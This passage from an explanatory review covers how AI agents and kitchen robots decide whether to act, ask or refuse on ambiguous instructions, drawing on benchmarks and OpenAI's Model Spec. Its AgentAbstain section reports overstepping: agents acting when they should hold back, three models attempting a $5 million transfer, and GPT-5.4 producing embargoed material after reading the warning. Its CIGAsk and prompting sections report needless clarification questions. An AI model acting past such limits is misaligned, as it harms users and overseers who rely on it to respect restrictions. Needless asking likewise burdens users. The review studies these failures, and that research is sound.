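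Acting seems reasonable if the bowls are interchangeable. Most adults know not to put metal in a microwave, so the robot can fairly safely assume good faith, and heating the wrong bowl does little harm. But suppose the person's soup is in the metal bowl and the plastic one is empty. She probably wants hot soup and hasn't thought about the metal. A robot that follows the benchmark's rule would heat the empty plastic bowl, leaving her soup cold. It should instead explain the problem and offer to move the soup.

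### When a kitchen robot should ask

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built *AmbiK*, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. In each pair, one instruction is ambiguous and the other is nearly identical but clear, such as pouring coffee into "a mug" or into "a ceramic mug". They classified the ambiguous tasks by what a robot needs to know to resolve them.

| Type | Share of pairs | Example | What a good robot does |
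|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 42% | Which mug to use for coffee | Asks every time |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Which appliance to use for toasting bread | Asks rarely, as a person would |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate to use for heating buffalo wings | Asks rarely, though an obvious question is more acceptable here |

Ivanova and colleagues base these expectations on Grice's account of cooperative conversation. People expect a robot to know that it should wash vegetables before making a salad, so anyone who wants them unwashed has to say so. Jackson and Williams similarly require a speaker to say so if she wants something other than the permitted vase. This requirement is fair only if she can predict what the robot will assume.

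Any microwave-safe plate will do for the buffalo wings. If two plates were safe, Jackson and Williams's robot would ask which one to use, because both would pass its checks. Ivanova and colleagues would have the robot choose either one, which is usually better because someone who says "a plate" rarely cares which one they get.

They tested several methods on four older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The methods included KnowNo and LofreeCP, a conformal method that compares repeated answers from the model and doesn't need its internal probabilities. The table below shows how often some combinations of method and model led to a request for help.

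| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

None of them asked noticeably more often about preferences, where they should always have asked. Ivanova and colleagues think the GPT models rarely asked because they gave one option a much higher score than the others.

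KnowNo with GPT-4 was technically correct not to ask in the safety tasks. But the options it kept contained only 6% of the keywords for the intended action, so the lack of a question doesn't show that it had identified the safe plate. A simpler method, which prompted GPT-4 for one action and whether it was certain, produced 37% of the keywords.

Another method in the comparison, LAP, comes closer to Jackson and Williams's check. It multiplies each option's score by the model's estimate of how likely the action is to be possible and safe. This can lower the metal bowl's score without excluding it. If the bowl scored 0.75 for intent and 0.3 for safety, the product would be about 0.23, which would still pass a threshold of 0.15. When run with GPT-4, LAP also never asked for help, and it did about as badly as KnowNo at finding the intended action.

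KnowNo does much better on its own kitchen dataset than on AmbiK. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated the experiment on that dataset with GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded 79% of the time. Those scenes contain about three or four objects, while AmbiK's contain 23 on average and its tasks often take many steps. Good results with two bowls on a bare counter may therefore not carry over to a crowded kitchen.

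### Adding the option to refuse

KnowNo either acts or asks, so it has no proper response to "place the metal bowl in the microwave". In *CLARA*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to separate clear, ambiguous and infeasible commands. Their system gives the language model the same command several times, each time with different examples and a reshuffled description of the scene. If the answers vary a lot, the system treats the command as uncertain and asks the model whether that type of robot could carry it out. If the model answers yes, the system asks the person a question; otherwise it classifies the command as infeasible.

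The right response depends on what the robot can do. If someone says "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with a coffee machine, a cooking robot can make coffee, while a cleaning robot can do nothing useful. A massage robot may need to ask who "he" is. On a dataset of about 5,000 commands for robots like these, CLARA classified 70% of commands correctly with its best model, compared with 54% for the best alternative.

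CLARA's feasibility check is more explicit than anything in KnowNo, but it wouldn't resolve the case of the two bowls. It tests whether the robot can do what the command says, and a robot can put "the bowl" in the microwave. It doesn't test each bowl separately. The check runs only if the model's answers vary, so it wouldn't run if the model chose the metal bowl every time.

CATWAY, which Derner published in November 2026, adds unsafe instructions to these categories and estimates the probability of each. In the main setting, the penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction is 20, four times the penalty for an ambiguous one. The robot acts only if

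p(clear) > 5 p(ambiguous) + 2 p(infeasible) + 18 p(unsafe)

If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be ambiguous, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the robot acts. If that 10% is instead 4% ambiguous and 6% unsafe, the right-hand side rises to 1.28 and the robot asks. In KnowNo's threshold, by contrast, a wrong option counts the same whether it would annoy someone or start a fire.

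Derner tested CATWAY with the small current models Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches. One of those told the model the penalties and let it choose the action with the lowest penalty, so describing the stakes in a prompt wasn't enough to match CATWAY. CATWAY's advantage was less consistent with unfamiliar types of robot, although it never did significantly worse than the simpler approaches.

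The tests also found a problem like the one Ivanova and colleagues had seen in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. CATWAY asks the model the same question ten times and counts the answers, which are often unanimous. A version that used only this count had to treat all unanimous answers alike, and with two of the six model configurations it never carried out a clear instruction. Adding the model's ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk solved this.

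Under CATWAY's definition, "place the bowl in the microwave" would probably count as a clear instruction if a rule banned metal, since only one permitted reading would remain. However, the household test takes its ambiguous instructions from AmbiK's preference tasks, where the robot can use any of the objects, so it doesn't measure how well current models recognize that a rule has removed the ambiguity.

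### Asking less often

To avoid unnecessary questions, *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to produce smaller conformal sets. It reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. This would help with the bowls if the training removed the metal one. But the guarantee still holds only on average, and it treats losing a safe option the same as losing a dangerous one.

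*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) prompts the model to give an option a likelihood of 1.0 if it is the only feasible one under the user's instruction. If the model treats microwaving metal as infeasible, the plastic bowl gets the maximum score, and the robot has no reason to ask. This is close to Jackson and Williams's rule, but it uses the language model's judgement instead of their simulation. It has the same weakness, because the plastic bowl would score 1.0 even if the soup was in the metal bowl.

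A robot may be able to settle that by looking. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a system that gathers new visual evidence, then uses it to choose a target or ask a better question. Looking into both bowls would require no effort from the person and might show the robot which one she meant. It could also reveal a third bowl that the robot hadn't seen.

For preferences, the robot can remember earlier answers. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) adapted AmbiK for this purpose, but found that AmbiK's annotators had expressed different preferences for the same category. The researchers replaced them with one invented user, whose tastes were consistent and changed less than real people's do. On unfamiliar kitchen scenarios, four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 98% accuracy with a method for learning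 those tastes, and 79% without any information about the user.

A robot's memory of someone's preferences can be evidence against the permitted reading, as the earlier conversation about the March backup was. If the person always eats from the metal bowl, the robot should suspect that she means that bowl and has forgotten that metal can't go in the microwave.

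## What are AI assistants told to do, and what do they do?

KnowNo compares scores with a calibrated threshold to determine whether to ask. General-purpose AI assistants usually don't have a rule this exact. Their developers write down how they want a model to behave and try to train it to behave that way, with mixed success.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI publishes its guidance in the Model Spec. Much of the guidance on taking actions dates from September 2025, when the company added principles for agents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare an agent to a consultant working for a client under an agreed scope of work.

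The wording and examples below come from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI has revised it several times since. The October 2026 revision reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and changed the guidance on side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements.

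If a user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When it can act on the world, it should be more cautious and try to limit irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

OpenAI also wants the model to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users mean well and have the goals of an average, reasonable person. This resembles Jackson and Williams's assumption of good faith, but it doesn't include assuming that the user knows the rules.

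For longer tasks, the user and the model should agree on what the model may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London. The model lists the bookings it plans to make, says it will assume she prefers non-stop flights, proposes a $4,000 budget and asks her to confirm all of this in one question. OpenAI warns against asking for approval of every trivial action, because users may get into the habit of saying yes.

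In another example, closer to the two backups, a user asks the model to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the model to propose showing her the list of newsletters first and archiving the promotions so that she can recover them, and to ask whether she agrees. A model that immediately starts deleting emails in bulk violates the guidance, even though she asked it to delete them.

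### What the guidance implies for a sole permitted candidate

These passages don't discuss an instruction with only one permitted reading, so what follows is an inference from them.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. A company that builds an agent on an OpenAI model can give it developer instructions, which override users' instructions. The model should resolve ambiguities by considering what the higher authority and the overall purpose of the situation imply. Suppose the company's instructions forbid deleting anything under a legal hold, and the administrator, as a user, says "delete the old backup". The March backup is under a hold, so the company's instructions forbid deleting it, which favours reading her instruction as meaning the June one.

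However, deleting June would be permanent, and OpenAI says the model's assumptions should be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. Deleting June wouldn't be acceptable if the administrator meant March, but moving it somewhere she can recover it from probably would be. A model that followed this guidance would fetch the plastic vase without waiting for an answer, but would either ask before permanently deleting June or start with a reversible step.

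The administrator may also have forgotten that there are two old backups. OpenAI lists a possible mistake by the user as one reason to ask for confirmation or clarification before doing anything that could have serious consequences. It also suggests saving a copy before an irreversible step, but that is less useful here because the administrator presumably doesn't want a copy of a backup.

If the agent suspects that the administrator wants to destroy evidence, the guidance differs from banking law, which requires banks to check suspicious payments with the customer. OpenAI tells its models not to take on the aim of enforcing laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing. A model could refuse to delete March, but it probably shouldn't report her to the company's lawyers on its own initiative. If the company wants the model to consult the lawyers about legal holds, it should say so in the developer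 instructions.

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so researchers have to test what the models do.

### Telling a model to ask

By default, models mostly answer without asking. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that changes when a prompt tells them to ask.

The researchers started with questions that had several known readings. For each conversation, they chose one reading as the user's and listed the details that distinguished it from the others. A simulated user, run by another language model, could reveal only those details. If the tested model answered under a different reading, the user corrected it. The user answered the model's questions about listed details and told it to use its best judgement on anything else. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns.

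The researchers counted three faults: incorrect assumptions, questions about something the model had already asked about or the user had already settled, and irrelevant questions. They gave irrelevant questions less weight early in a conversation, when more readings were still open. A clean conversation had none of these faults.

The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. The figures for the three faults and the number of turns are averages per conversation.

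| | No advice on ambiguity | Told always to ask | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions, weighted | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Clean conversations | 32% | 25% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 63% | 60% | 65% |

Telling the model to always ask first prevented about two thirds of the incorrect assumptions but made conversations more than twice as long. The model often kept asking for finer distinctions after the user had already clarified the question. For example, if a user explained that a "why" question was about ability, not motive, the model might then ask which kind of ability she meant.

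The prompt was extreme. It described the upcoming queries as ambiguous and required the model to clarify every ambiguity and make no assumptions. The results show the drawbacks of asking questions indiscriminately, but they provide little evidence about asking a single question before deleting something.

To write the tuned prompt, Dutta and colleagues collected 600 conversations, half with no advice and half with the instruction to ask. An automated coding assistant looked for recurring mistakes and revised the prompt to prevent them. It then repeated the process with the conversations in reverse order, and the researchers kept only the rules that appeared both times.

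Under the final prompt's eight rules, the model should ask only about genuine ambiguities, put all its questions into one turn, and accept each answer as final. It shouldn't ask about anything with a clear conventional default, but shouldn't silently choose the best-known reading either.

The prompt also increased the share of clean conversations from 36% to 45% in database query tasks and from 20% to 32% in chart tasks. In the chart tasks, even the instruction always to ask did better than no advice, with 30% clean conversations. A table of data limits what a chart request can mean, so the model had fewer opportunities to ask pointless questions. A request to an agent choosing between two backups also has few possible meanings.

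Some of the improvement may come from the statement in the tuned prompt that the queries are ambiguous. The instruction always to ask includes this information too, but a model given no advice has to detect the ambiguity itself, as it would if an administrator wrote "delete the old backup" without saying that her instruction was ambiguous.

The count of incorrect assumptions also depends on how the researchers chose the users' readings. They turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading, however obscure. A model that never asked and always gave the same answer to a question could be right first time in at most about 31% of them. GPT-5.4 with no advice had a clean conversation 32% of the time, which is about that limit. If most real users mean the popular reading, its assumptions would be right much more often.

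In other ways the test favours acting. The simulated user is supposed to correct every wrong assumption, so c, the chance of a timely correction in the earlier comparison, is close to 1. A wrong answer also does no lasting damage. The study doesn't show whether stating assumptions helps, because the AmbigQA prompt always told the model to state them.

Dutta and colleagues list "confirmation-seeking" as a mistake, in which the model has correctly worked out what the user wants but still asks her to confirm it. Their formula penalizes such a question only if the same point has come up before. An agent that asked the administrator once whether she wants June deleted would use a turn but receive no penalty. It would be penalized if it asked again after she had said yes, which seems right.

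### Recognizing ambiguity without mentioning it

A model that answers an ambiguous question without asking for clarification may have failed to detect the ambiguity, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these two cases. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. In one test, the models had to answer each question, and in the other, they had to say whether it was ambiguous.

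When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time, but they almost never mentioned the ambiguity when answering. Typically, more than 95% of responses contained an answer. Models from Anthropic's Claude family asked clarifying questions most often, but in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

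The gap is real, but the models may have been worse at recognizing ambiguity than the title suggests. Most were noticeably worse at identifying unambiguous questions than ambiguous ones, particularly without supporting material. A model that labels nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't tell them from the rest. If such a model asked for clarification whenever it judged an instruction ambiguous, it would ask many unnecessary questions. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, identifying about 90% of the unambiguous questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

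The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old. Their instructions were to answer, which gave them little encouragement to do anything else.

Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie suggest that the models took supporting text as a sign that the question was answerable. The study didn't test agents, but looking up the backups might have a similar effect on one. Once the agent has found a June backup that it is free to delete, it may treat the instruction as settled without considering whether the administrator meant March.

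### When agents should hold back

Asking matters more when an agent can change things. The AgentAbstain benchmark tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. The tasks differ in a detail of the instruction, the environment or the available tools. A log of the agent's actions shows whether it took the critical step, and a language model judges its final message.

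Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks that called for action, but held back correctly in only 59% of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks in a pair right 59.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 almost matched it with 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly more often than Opus 4.7 (90.5% against 76.5%) but held back correctly less often (65.4% against 79.0%).

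The models did worse on pairs with an ambiguous action. On average, they got both halves right in about 39% of pairs, and the best model did so in 53.3%. Nearly all the errors came from acting when they should not have.

The models weren't noticeably more careful when the stakes were high. They refused or asked about as often when a task would change something, such as by deleting a file, as when it would only produce a report. In one simulated task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account didn't have enough money. Operators therefore can't rely on these models to ask more often as the possible loss grows.

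An agent can also find a relevant rule and fail to apply it. In some tasks, the problem became visible only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the cases where an agent should have held back from such a task but didn't, one of its tools had already given it the warning information. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking some material as confidential and embargoed, then produced the material anyway. Similarly, an agent might read in the register that March is under a hold, mention the hold and still delete March.

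Newer models in a family weren't always better at this. Liu and colleagues found that the Claude and Gemini families had improved mainly by holding back more reliably, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models and DeepSeek's had become better at acting but worse at holding back. The benchmark predates the current generation, including the GPT-6.2 models that Releasebot lists for November 2026, so its percentages may not describe the assistants people use now. But the differences between families are a reason to test the new models rather than assume that greater ability has solved the problem.

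### Training a model to ask useful questions

Developers can also train a model to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that rewards a model separately for asking when a question is ambiguous and for asking something that helps.

One of their examples is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", asked about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. During training, the model can think, ask a question or answer. If it asks, GPT-4o, which is given the intended year, replies as the user. The model attempts each problem five times, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely in future. Part of the reward depends on how closely the final answer matches the correct one.

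Another part is a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask.

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The question is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The model gets no extra reward for not asking for clarification when a question is clear. Otherwise, it could collect rewards on clear questions by never asking.

The remaining part measures how much the user's reply helped. A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. If y* is the correct answer, the information gained is

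log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without it)

If this copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.6 with it, the gain is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Li and colleagues multiply the gain by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.33. "Which year do you mean?" could receive that reward, while a request for "more details" that brought no useful reply would receive almost none. They limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 before multiplying, so that one very informative reply can't dominate the training. They keep the copy fixed because otherwise the value of the same reply would change as the model changed.

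They trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on PACIFIC, a set of financial questions about tables. Answers are scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose whether to ask | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
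| Train on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

With prompting alone, the model asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. Training on examples improved the answers but didn't teach the model to ask at all. When Li and colleagues removed the bonus from CIGAsk, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous questions. When they removed the reward for information, it gave worse answers after asking.

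CIGAsk still asks for clarification too often. Only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, CIGAsk would have asked about roughly 270 of the 310 ambiguous questions and 430 of the 1,640 clear ones, so about 60% of its requests for clarification would have been unnecessary.

When only one reading is permitted, the effect of the training would depend on how the labeller marked the examples. If the labeller marks "delete the old backup" as "ambiguous" because two backups fit the words, the model loses 0.3 for deleting the June backup without asking. If the labeller marks it as "clear" because one of the two is under a hold, the model loses 0.3 for asking. The bonus can't teach the model which approach is better, because the labeller has already decided.

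The reward also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake causes. Reporting the wrong year's figure lowers the reward by the same amount whether the user is curious or about to file a tax return. To use this method for agents, developers could add a penalty that grows with the damage from a wrong action. The model might then learn to ask before deleting June but not before fetching a vase.

### A test that changes only the permission

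None of these benchmarks isolates the case in which permissions rule out all but one reading. Dutta and colleagues, Su and Cardie, and Li and colleagues tested questions about facts and data, where no reading was off limits. AgentAbstain includes actions and restrictions, but its tasks are always fully specified when the agent should act, so the agent never has to use a restriction to interpret an ambiguous instruction. The agent can also recognize AgentAbstain's ambiguous actions from the instruction or its tools, whereas "the old backup" looks clear until the agent lists the backups.

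The kitchen scenarios with metal and plastic bowls come closer, but they count the safe bowl as the right answer by definition.

A better test would keep the same instruction, the same two backups and the same tools, and change only the register of legal holds.

| Version | March backup | June backup | Response under Jackson and Williams's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No hold | No hold | Ask which one |
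| B | Hold | No hold | Delete June and state the assumption |
| C | No hold | Hold | Delete March and state the assumption |
| D | Hold | Hold | Refuse and explain why |

The main comparison is between A and B. Suppose an agent deletes June without waiting in 10% of its runs of version A and 70% of its runs of version B. The versions differ only in the hold on March, so the hold accounts for the difference of 60 percentage points. If the agent deletes June equally often in both versions, it isn't using the hold to interpret the instruction, even if deleting June looks sensible in version B.

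Version C checks whether an agent prefers one backup regardless of what the register shows. The March backup is older, so an agent might always take "the old backup" to mean March. That agent would appear to follow the rule in version C but would destroy evidence in version B. Version D tests whether an agent can recognize that no reading is permitted.

The researchers should record silent action, stated assumptions, confirmation questions, open questions and refusals separately. They should use the system's log to determine what the agent did, since an agent may claim to have waited when it didn't. They should also record whether the agent opened the register, because an agent that never saw the hold has made a different mistake from one that saw it and drew the wrong conclusion.

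The researchers shouldn't automatically mark deleting the June backup as correct in version B. They could instead simulate an administrator who has a particular backup in mind and reveals it if the agent asks. In the earlier model with two backups and 80% of speakers acting in good faith, 50 out of every 60 people who gave the instruction meant June. An agent that always acted would delete the wrong backup for the other ten, while one that always asked would avoid this but interrupt all 60. The researchers could add up the losses from wrong deletions and unnecessary questions, then repeat the calculation with different shares of speakers acting in good faith.

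Further pairs could change one other fact while leaving March under a hold:

- In one version the administrator has acknowledged the lawyers' notice, and in the other she was on leave when it went out. An agent that considers what she knows should ask more often in the second.
- The storage system keeps deleted backups for 30 days, or erases them immediately. An agent that considers the possible loss should ask more often when it can't undo the deletion.
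- March is under a hold, or is on a server that the agent can't reach. An agent that considers what the administrator knows should ask more often about the server, since she is less likely to know about the agent's access than about a company-wide hold.

The test would need many examples. AgentAbstain has 30 to 39 pairs for each type of problem. With 30 pairs, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which could hide a large difference between two models. With 400, the margin is about 5 points. The examples should also cover more than backups, or developers might train a model to recognize legal holds without teaching it about permissions in general.

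Even a large test of this kind would use invented administrators, so it couldn't show how often real administrators mean the permitted backup. To measure that, researchers could give people a reason to delete a particular backup, tell only some of them about the hold, and record what, if anything, they type to the agent.
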